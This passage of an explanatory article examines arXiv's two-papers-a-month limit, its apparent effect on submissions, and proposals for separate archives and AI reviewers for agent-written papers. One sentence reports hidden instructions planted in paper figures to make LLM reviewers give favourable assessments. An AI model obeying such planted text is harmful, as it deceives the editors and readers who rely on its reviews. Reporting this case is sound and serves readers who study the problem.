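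闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported on arXiv's answers to common questions about the new rule. A paper counts toward the two-paper limit even if arXiv rejects it, because a moderator has spent time on it. The limit covers all categories combined, so an author can't post two papers in artificial intelligence and another two in machine learning. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors, and it doesn't count at all if the submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it.

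arXiv offers no special route for conference deadlines or for people who have a backlog of finished papers. It advises them to plan ahead.

The limit applies only to new submissions, but replacements have a separate limit. Once a paper has gone through five versions, its authors may post only one replacement a week. arXiv may also ask a particular author to submit less than the general rule allows.

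Since 2024, arXiv has also limited each person to three active submissions at a time, which seems to mean papers it has neither announced nor rejected. This can make the rule stricter than it looks. If someone submits two papers in October and both stay on hold, they can submit one more in November, but must wait for a decision on one of the three before submitting another.

Teams can avoid most of this by taking turns submitting. Five co-authors may post ten papers a month between them, while a solo author may post only two. The table shows what happens if the team and the solo author each have 12 papers ready and arXiv accepts everything promptly.

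| Who has 12 papers ready | Most they can post in the first month | Months needed for all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 2 | 6 |
| Two co-authors taking turns | 4 | 3 |
| Five co-authors taking turns | 10 | 2 |
| Six or more co-authors taking turns | 12 | 1 |

One rejection would push the solo author's last paper into a seventh month, but it wouldn't delay the five co-authors, because they have eight unused slots in the second month.

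Taking turns submitting doesn't break any rules as long as the submitter really is an author. The *Submission Guidelines* mostly rule out submission by third parties, so a paper mill can't hire strangers to upload its papers. But some mills sell places on the author list. Each customer can submit one paper from their own account, so the monthly limit never affects the mill.

### What happened in October

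arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education, 4.4 percent more than in September. October is a day longer, so the increase per calendar day was only about 1 percent. But both months had 22 weekdays, which makes the increase per weekday the full 4.4 percent. The choice of measure also matters for earlier years.

| September to October | Total | Per calendar day | Per weekday |
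|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2024 | +8% | +5% | −1% |
| Computer science, 2025 | +7% | +4% | +2% |
| All of arXiv, 2026 | +4% | +1% | +4% |

October 2026 looks stronger than usual in submissions per weekday and weaker in submissions per calendar day. The weekday figures are the better guide because far fewer people submit papers at weekends. They show no sign that the limit reduced the total, although comparing all of arXiv with single fields is not ideal.

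The growth earlier in 2026 supports the same conclusion. Monthly submissions rose from just over 30,000 in March to 40,363 in September, or about 5 percent a month, and both months had 22 weekdays. Another 5 percent rise would have brought October to about 42,400, only about 200 more than arXiv received.

We still can't tell from one month of data how many papers arXiv would have received without the limit. If the number is 42,000, the limit had no effect on the total. If it is 45,000, the limit stopped about 2,800 papers, or 6 percent. The higher number is plausible because mathematics submissions grew faster year over year in September than in August.

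arXiv announced the limit on the day it took effect, so authors had no reason to rush their October papers out in September. But some may have submitted fewer papers in October because they were confused about the rules, and others may have needed a few weeks to work out who should submit what. The effect could therefore grow or shrink over the next few months.

The total is also a poor measure of what arXiv is trying to achieve. Suppose 500 people had each planned to submit eight papers in October. The limit would have stopped 3,000 of those 4,000 papers. If moderators would have rejected half of the 3,000 anyway, the public total would be only 1,500 lower, a drop of less than 4 percent. But moderators would have had 3,000 fewer papers to look at, all from the kind of author Dietterich complains about. If the limit is working, the first signs should be shorter holds and fewer support tickets.

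If the prolific submitters have co-authors, some of the 3,000 papers would come in from other accounts instead, and moderators would save less time. One way to check for this would be to count the accounts that submitted exactly two papers, and how many of those had rarely submitted before.

November will be a slightly better test. Submissions usually fall sharply from October to November, but in the earlier examples this was mostly because November had two or three fewer weekdays. In 2026 it has only one fewer. If submissions per weekday stayed at October's rate, arXiv would receive about 40,200 papers in November. If they declined slightly, as in earlier years, it would receive between 38,000 and 40,000. A total well below 38,000 would be the first sign that the limit is reducing submissions, though a quiet month could also produce a total that low.

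### Should everyone have the same limit?

Avasthi argues that if a small group of authors submits most of the bad papers, as Dietterich says, arXiv should restrict that group instead of everyone. The limit applies even in fields that have grown much more slowly than artificial intelligence. She expects paper mills to get around it by rotating submitters, while it restricts a laboratory with three papers from two years of work, a student who wants to post thesis chapters, or anyone facing a conference deadline.

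The laboratory is the weakest of these examples, because a second member can submit the third paper. The student has a better case, because posting five chapters as separate single-author papers would take three months. The delay could also hurt a theorist who works alone and is racing a rival to publish a third result in the same month.

The limit of two papers a month allows 24 a year, while Lemire estimates that highly productive professors might once have written five solid manuscripts a year. The limit is far above what almost anyone managed before AI, although Avasthi writes that arXiv is restoring the old ceiling on how fast people can write. It mainly affects authors who submit papers in bursts and those who now work at a pace like Schwartz's with BootLoops.

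Counting rejected papers toward the limit seems harder to defend. An author with one slot left may hold back an unusual paper that a moderator might turn down and submit a safe one instead. arXiv has a good reason for the rule, because rejections take time too, and without it people could keep submitting bad papers without using up their slots. As a compromise, arXiv could return the slot when an author wins an appeal, which would protect authors from moderators' mistakes without helping those who submit junk.

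Avasthi and arXiv also disagree about what a preprint server is for. arXiv wants complete, polished papers and complains about thin ones. Avasthi wants researchers to share work in progress, such as a single figure with its data, a failed experiment or a small improvement to a method. These can help other laboratories months or years before a full paper would appear. A monthly limit pushes authors to combine small results into larger papers. This discourages them from slicing up one study to lengthen their CVs, but it also holds back small results that would have been useful on their own.

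Elise Cutts (2026), a science journalist, thinks slowing down may be good for science, and points out that publishing more papers is not the same as making progress. In *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, she compares the limit to Slowly, a pen-pal app that delays messages. She received fewer letters on the app, and she took more care over her own when she couldn't quickly send another.

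The comparison works only if authors respond by writing fewer and better papers. They might instead queue the same papers and post two a month until the queue is empty. An AI agent can add papers much faster than the limit allows them to be posted, so its user eventually has to choose which ones to post, and we can hope they choose their best work. For someone who writes three papers in a busy month and none in the next, the limit only delays the third paper briefly.

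Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to handle the growth. She suggests that authors attach the evidence that real research produces, such as raw data, code, lab protocols and a record of what the AI tools did. Software could then check whether the statistics follow from the data and whether the methods support the claims. Papers that link to such evidence would be posted quickly, while the rest would wait for a closer look.

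This could catch some of the worst failures. A program that compared Denario's peptide paper with its code might have detected that the solver was missing. But the proposal fits some fields much better than others. It fits mathematics poorly because a proof on paper has no raw data, and mathematics submissions roughly doubled in the year to September. Agents also produce code and logs automatically, while a person may have to spend days tidying up theirs, so the fast route could favor agents. Someone would also have to test and install the software, which Sigurdsson says is the hard part.

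arXiv's answer to its critics is that the limit is a stopgap. Boboris writes that it gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and to work out what it should expect of authors who use advanced AI. A uniform limit has the advantage that software can enforce it at once, and no moderator has to decide whether a particular person could really have written eight papers in a month. That is a reasonable case for a temporary rule. It gets weaker the longer the rule stays, and Avasthi is right that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust it without naming any conditions for lifting it.

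Authors who need more than two slots a month may also find it hard to submit their papers elsewhere. The Center for Open Science stopped accepting submissions to its general server, OSF Preprints, in August 2025. Cutts reports that several journals and conferences have introduced limits similar to arXiv's.

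## Should papers written by AI agents have their own archive?

A separate archive suits people who are open about using agents to write papers, and several already exist. These archives probably won't reduce the work of arXiv's moderators much, though, because people who pass off an agent's paper as their own have no reason to submit it there. A lot of research also mixes human and AI work too closely to sort into two archives.

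### The Denario team's case for separation

By April 2026, the Denario team was running Parallel ArXiv, an archive only for papers by AI systems. *The Parallel Science Project* gives four reasons for keeping these papers separate from papers by humans.

One argument for a separate archive is that readers should know at once whether a person, an AI system or both produced a paper, partly because agents fail in different ways from people. Denario, for example, wrote up a calculation on peptides without noticing that the solver was missing, which few people would do. Readers who know that an agent wrote a paper know to check for such errors.

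The team also wants to develop separate standards for evaluating AI-written papers. Nobody has settled how to judge papers that take an hour and a few dollars to produce, and an experiment with AI reviewers does less harm on a separate site than at a journal that careers depend on.

A third reason is that the archive would leave a dated public record of what agents can do. In April, for example, it showed that an unsupervised system could produce an 18-page analysis of maps from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope for $4.10. The record could also include failures, because each project saves every step in its own online folder from the start. That would help correct the bias from hearing mainly about AI's successes. *AI agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers* proposes a similar experiment, in which agents work on open questions and review one another in public, although its author does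 not expect today's models to make major contributions on their own.

Finally, the team argues that agents could submit papers faster than an archive's human moderators can review them. So far this is a worry about the future. On April 9, Parallel ArXiv's numbering for the month had reached at least 16, a tiny fraction of arXiv's intake. But 12 agents working nonstop at Denario's original pace of 30 minutes per paper would write about 17,000 papers a month.

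### How Parallel ArXiv works

Parallel ArXiv looks like arXiv because the team built it from arXiv's open-source code. When an agent system finishes a paper, it posts the paper on GitHub, a website for sharing code. GitHub notifies the archive, which copies the PDF, title and abstract, and lists the paper within 60 to 90 seconds. A daily check finds any papers the notifications missed.

Each paper gets a permanent number in arXiv's format with PX in front, so PX:2604.00001 is the first paper of April 2026. An LLM picks one of 21 broad subject areas based on the title and abstract, and a second LLM picks the exact category. No person selects papers at this stage, although people supervise one of the three groups of agents that supply the papers.

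AI reviewers then assess the papers on a companion site. The team plans to add software that reruns the calculations, and to give more computing time to agents whose papers pass both the review and the rerun. Until then, a paper that gets a bad review can stay online without consequences.

The archive's AI reviewer, Skepthical, also reviewed the proposal itself. It pointed out that the team had no stated policy on spam, retractions or who is responsible for mistakes. It also found a flaw that is serious for an archive that promises a permanent record. The software creates a new version only if the title, author, abstract or categories change, so an agent could correct a wrong number in a table without creating one.

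Skepthical tried to check four of the proposal's claims against the works cited for them, but two of the checks failed for technical reasons, one because the file was too large to download.

### Two ventures from November 2026

The alphaXiv experiment with 936 agents, whose studies scored well for rigor and less well for novelty, also produced an archive. Torres reports that it includes the 9,500 messages the agents exchanged in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves, so readers can see how a study developed as well as its results. Samuel Schmidgall, one of the experiment's leaders, had earlier tried a smaller version with Michael Moor. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), they let groups of agents upload reports to a shared server and read one another's. Agents with access to their earlier research performed better.

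MoltJournal, founded by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, is a preprint server where agents submit, review and revise papers. It has no editor-in-chief, and software enforces its five rules. Agents need credits to publish, which they can earn only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Anyone can download a log of every submission, review and decision.

| Archive | Who is accountable | Who checks the papers | Number of papers |
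|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ArXiv | The AI system is named as author, with no stated policy on who corrects mistakes | AI reviewers, after posting | At least 16 by April 9, 2026 |
| alphaXiv's agent archive | Most plausibly the people who run the 35 laboratories | Agent reviewers, plus a guest editor's programs | 936 in November 2026 |
| MoltJournal | The log shows which agent did what, but the rules Torres describes name no responsible person | Panels of agents, from different model families where possible | Torres gives no figure |

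MoltJournal's credits address a problem arXiv has never solved: more submissions don't bring more moderators. If every paper needs three reviews and an agent has to write three to publish one, the supply of reviews keeps up automatically. But the credits hardly limit the number of papers, because three reviews would cost about 11 cents at the price alphaXiv's agents paid. A tighter limit would depend on how strictly the editor judges the reviews.

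All three are weakest on accountability. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Steinn Sigurdsson recalls that arXiv originally "ran on reputational risk", since physicists who posted bad papers would become known for it. An agent has no career to damage, and its operator can replace it with a new copy, so reputation can deter bad papers only if a person is attached to each one.

GenRxiv, another archive for AI-generated research, requires authors to be people with an ORCID iD, a permanent identification number for researchers, and to confirm that they have checked the work. However, they don't have to say what the AI did. Readers therefore have someone to hold responsible but get little of the provenance that the Denario team wants.

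### Who would use a separate archive?

Hiring committees and funders reward ordinary preprints, so an author gains little by labeling a paper as an agent's work. The label may make people take a good paper less seriously, and an author whose paper is bad would rather nobody knew an agent wrote it. Few astronomers disclose even that they used AI to edit their language, which is a much smaller admission than submitting to an archive for agents' papers.

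Supporters of a separate archive can reply that some people want papers labeled as AI-written. Developers need somewhere to show what their systems can do, and researchers who study agents need papers of known origin. In *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers*, Monperrus also expects career incentives based on publications to collapse once AI can produce papers at scale, which would leave less reason to hide an agent's role. But universities change their hiring criteria slowly, and for now anyone padding a CV would still choose arXiv.

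Readers may also avoid a separate archive. Sigurdsson expects AI to produce many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about, and these are easy to ignore when they are all in one place. The Denario team would let papers in each archive cite those in the other, and let authors submit an agent's best results to the human literature after people have reviewed them. Someone would first have to find those results, and if the archive received 1,000 papers a month and an expert needed 20 minutes for each, the screening would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs.

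The main readers of such an archive might be other agents. The result from *AgentRxiv* suggests that an archive could be useful to them even if few people read it.

Another danger is that no single archive will attract enough papers to matter. *Preprint servers of AI generated papers* lists several more, including ai.viXra, ai-archive.io, the Journal of AI-generated Papers and clawXiv. One called rxiVerse charges $19 per submission, several times what it costs an agent to write the paper. With so many small archives, none has a complete record of what agents can do.

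### Papers that fit neither archive

Contaldi's study of arXiv's growth would be hard to assign to either a human or an AI archive, because Claude wrote the first draft under his close supervision. The paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song would be hard to assign too, because they checked and simplified an algorithm that came mainly from AI. Putting either paper in an AI archive would hide how much people contributed, while putting it in a human archive would obscure AI's role, which separate archives are supposed to make clear.

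*The Parallel Science Project*, which itself lists Claude as an author alongside the human team, suggests choosing the archive by the degree of human involvement, but does not say how much is enough. Avasthi counts research as human even when agents run the analyses overnight.

A shared archive avoids the problem. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that accepts papers by both people and agents and uses AI reviewers to screen them all. Guowei Huang, one of its creators, argues that only the quality of the work should matter, not who produced it. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes another shared platform, where papers improve through repeated feedback and authors can hold small online conferences on a topic. Both give up the separation that was the point of the Denario team's proposal, and both rely heavily on AI to judge quality.

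### When the reviewers share the authors' mistakes

An AI reviewer may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Yue Shen, whose team used agents in a protein design competition, found that a separate reviewer agent helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Torres writes that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden instructions in the figures of published papers for LLM reviewers to give a good assessment.

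*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses an economic model to show how shared mistakes could distort a whole literature. Some papers simply repeat the AI's answer to a question, while others are careful independent work. A summary of the literature then adopts the majority view. If *s* is the share of papers that repeat the AI, *q* the chance that a careful paper is right, and *r* the chance that reviewers accept a paper that disagrees with the AI, the summary corrects a wrong AI as long as

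s < 1 − 1 / (q(1 + r))

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 papers on a question repeat the AI's wrong answer. If 80 percent of the 700 careful papers are right, 560 papers give the correct answer and 440 the wrong one, so the summary is correct. If AI reviewers reject half of the papers that disagree with the AI, only 280 correct papers remain, and the summary becomes wrong. In the formula, the share of AI papers needed to make the summary wrong falls from 37.5 percent to about 17 percent.

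The paper proposes a preprint server without peer review, so that the summary can draw on every dissenting paper. It criticizes arXiv's peer-review rule for computer science surveys for bringing back the same filter. Its example also gives a reason for a separate archive. If the 300 papers that repeat the AI were stored elsewhere, the remaining 280 correct papers would outnumber the 140 wrong ones even after the biased review. But this works only if authors label those 300 papers honestly and the summary doesn't draw on both archives.

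Choosing reviewers from different model families, as MoltJournal tries to do, should help catch mistakes peculiar to one model, but it helps less with mistakes that all the models learned from the same literature. Running the code is a better test because it can reveal a missing solver regardless of which model does the review.

### Labels on existing servers

Skepthical suggested that the Denario team compare its archive with the simpler alternative of labeling AI-generated papers on servers such as arXiv. Submitters might choose between "language help", "help with the research" and "mostly produced by an agent", and readers could filter their daily listings by label. Contaldi's paper would get the second or third label but would still appear in search results with other work on the subject.

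Labels depend on honest authors as much as a separate archive does. They also leave every paper in the same moderation queue, so they would help readers more than moderators. A server could send papers with the last label through automatic checks first, but if that caused long delays, fewer authors would choose that label.

*Preprint servers of AI generated papers* argues that arXiv should ideally run the separate archive itself and record which AI system produced each paper and how far people guided or checked it. In practice, this would be close to labeling AI papers on arXiv and giving them their own queue. It seems the best of these options, because readers already know arXiv and a mislabeled paper could be moved to the other section. However, arXiv would need money and staff for it, and it currently forbids listing an AI as an author.

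### How SocArXiv and other servers have responded

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, accepted 3,162 papers in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024. It doesn't know how many it received, but its rejection rate rose sharply. Every moderator sees every incoming paper because the software can't sort papers by subject, and moderators also have to approve revisions.

SocArXiv first narrowed its scope. It used to also take humanities papers, but a lot of the junk it received was in religion, philosophy and language studies, where it had no expert moderators. It now sends humanities authors to Knowledge Commons, an established humanities archive that agreed to the arrangement. It also requires submitting authors to have an ORCID iD. In November 2025, it paused submissions about AI models and the future of AI for about three months, with exceptions for peer-reviewed papers and some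 empirical work on AI in society.

These limits did not stop the growth. In the 30 days to February 16, 2026, SocArXiv accepted 355 new papers, a pace of about 4,300 a year. Some of the increase may be ordinary growth in social science, since the papers had passed moderation under the stricter rules.

The pause gave SocArXiv time to write a policy. Its director, Philip Cohen, asked readers what limits to set on AI use and requested human-generated comments. The resulting *AI Policy* (2026), dated March 8, allows translation, copyediting, literature searches and data analysis with AI if authors disclose them. It bans AI-generated text used word for word, simulated human subjects, and papers to which people contributed only prompts. The ban on AI-generated text makes the policy stricter than arXiv's approach.

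The line between copyediting and generating text will be hard to enforce. If an LLM rewrites every sentence of a paragraph that a Brazilian sociologist drafted in English, moderators could reasonably classify the result as either. The policy lists warning signs such as grand theories with "fanciful equations" and papers made up of many short sections. It also acknowledges that LLMs will probably learn from the published rules and produce papers that superficially comply with them.

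Cohen (2026) writes that SocArXiv insists on human judgment and won't enter a technological arms race. He is happy to send people who submit AI-generated work to aiXiv. For moderators, having somewhere to send rejected authors may be the most practical benefit of a separate archive, since those authors then have less reason to appeal or try again.

engrXiv's *AI Policy* adapts SocArXiv's rules for engineering and also excludes papers about AI that have little to do with the field. engrXiv has a financial reason to be strict. As engrXiv's *AI slop* (2025) explains, it pays for hosting and a DOI whenever a bad paper gets through. It warned that closer checks would slow down posting and catch some legitimate work too.

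The larger servers are more permissive. bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, require authors to describe their use of AI and take responsibility for the content. SSRN also requires disclosure, and none of the three lets authors list an AI as a co-author. OSF said in the rules for its general server, which is now closed to new papers, that work mostly generated by AI was not welcome.

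*AI Content is Tainting Preprints* (Price, 2025) excerpts a Nature report that says many preprint servers are nonprofits with little money for screening. PsyArXiv, the psychology server, now checks papers before they go online instead of afterward. More than 100 volunteers once spent three weeks clearing its backlog.
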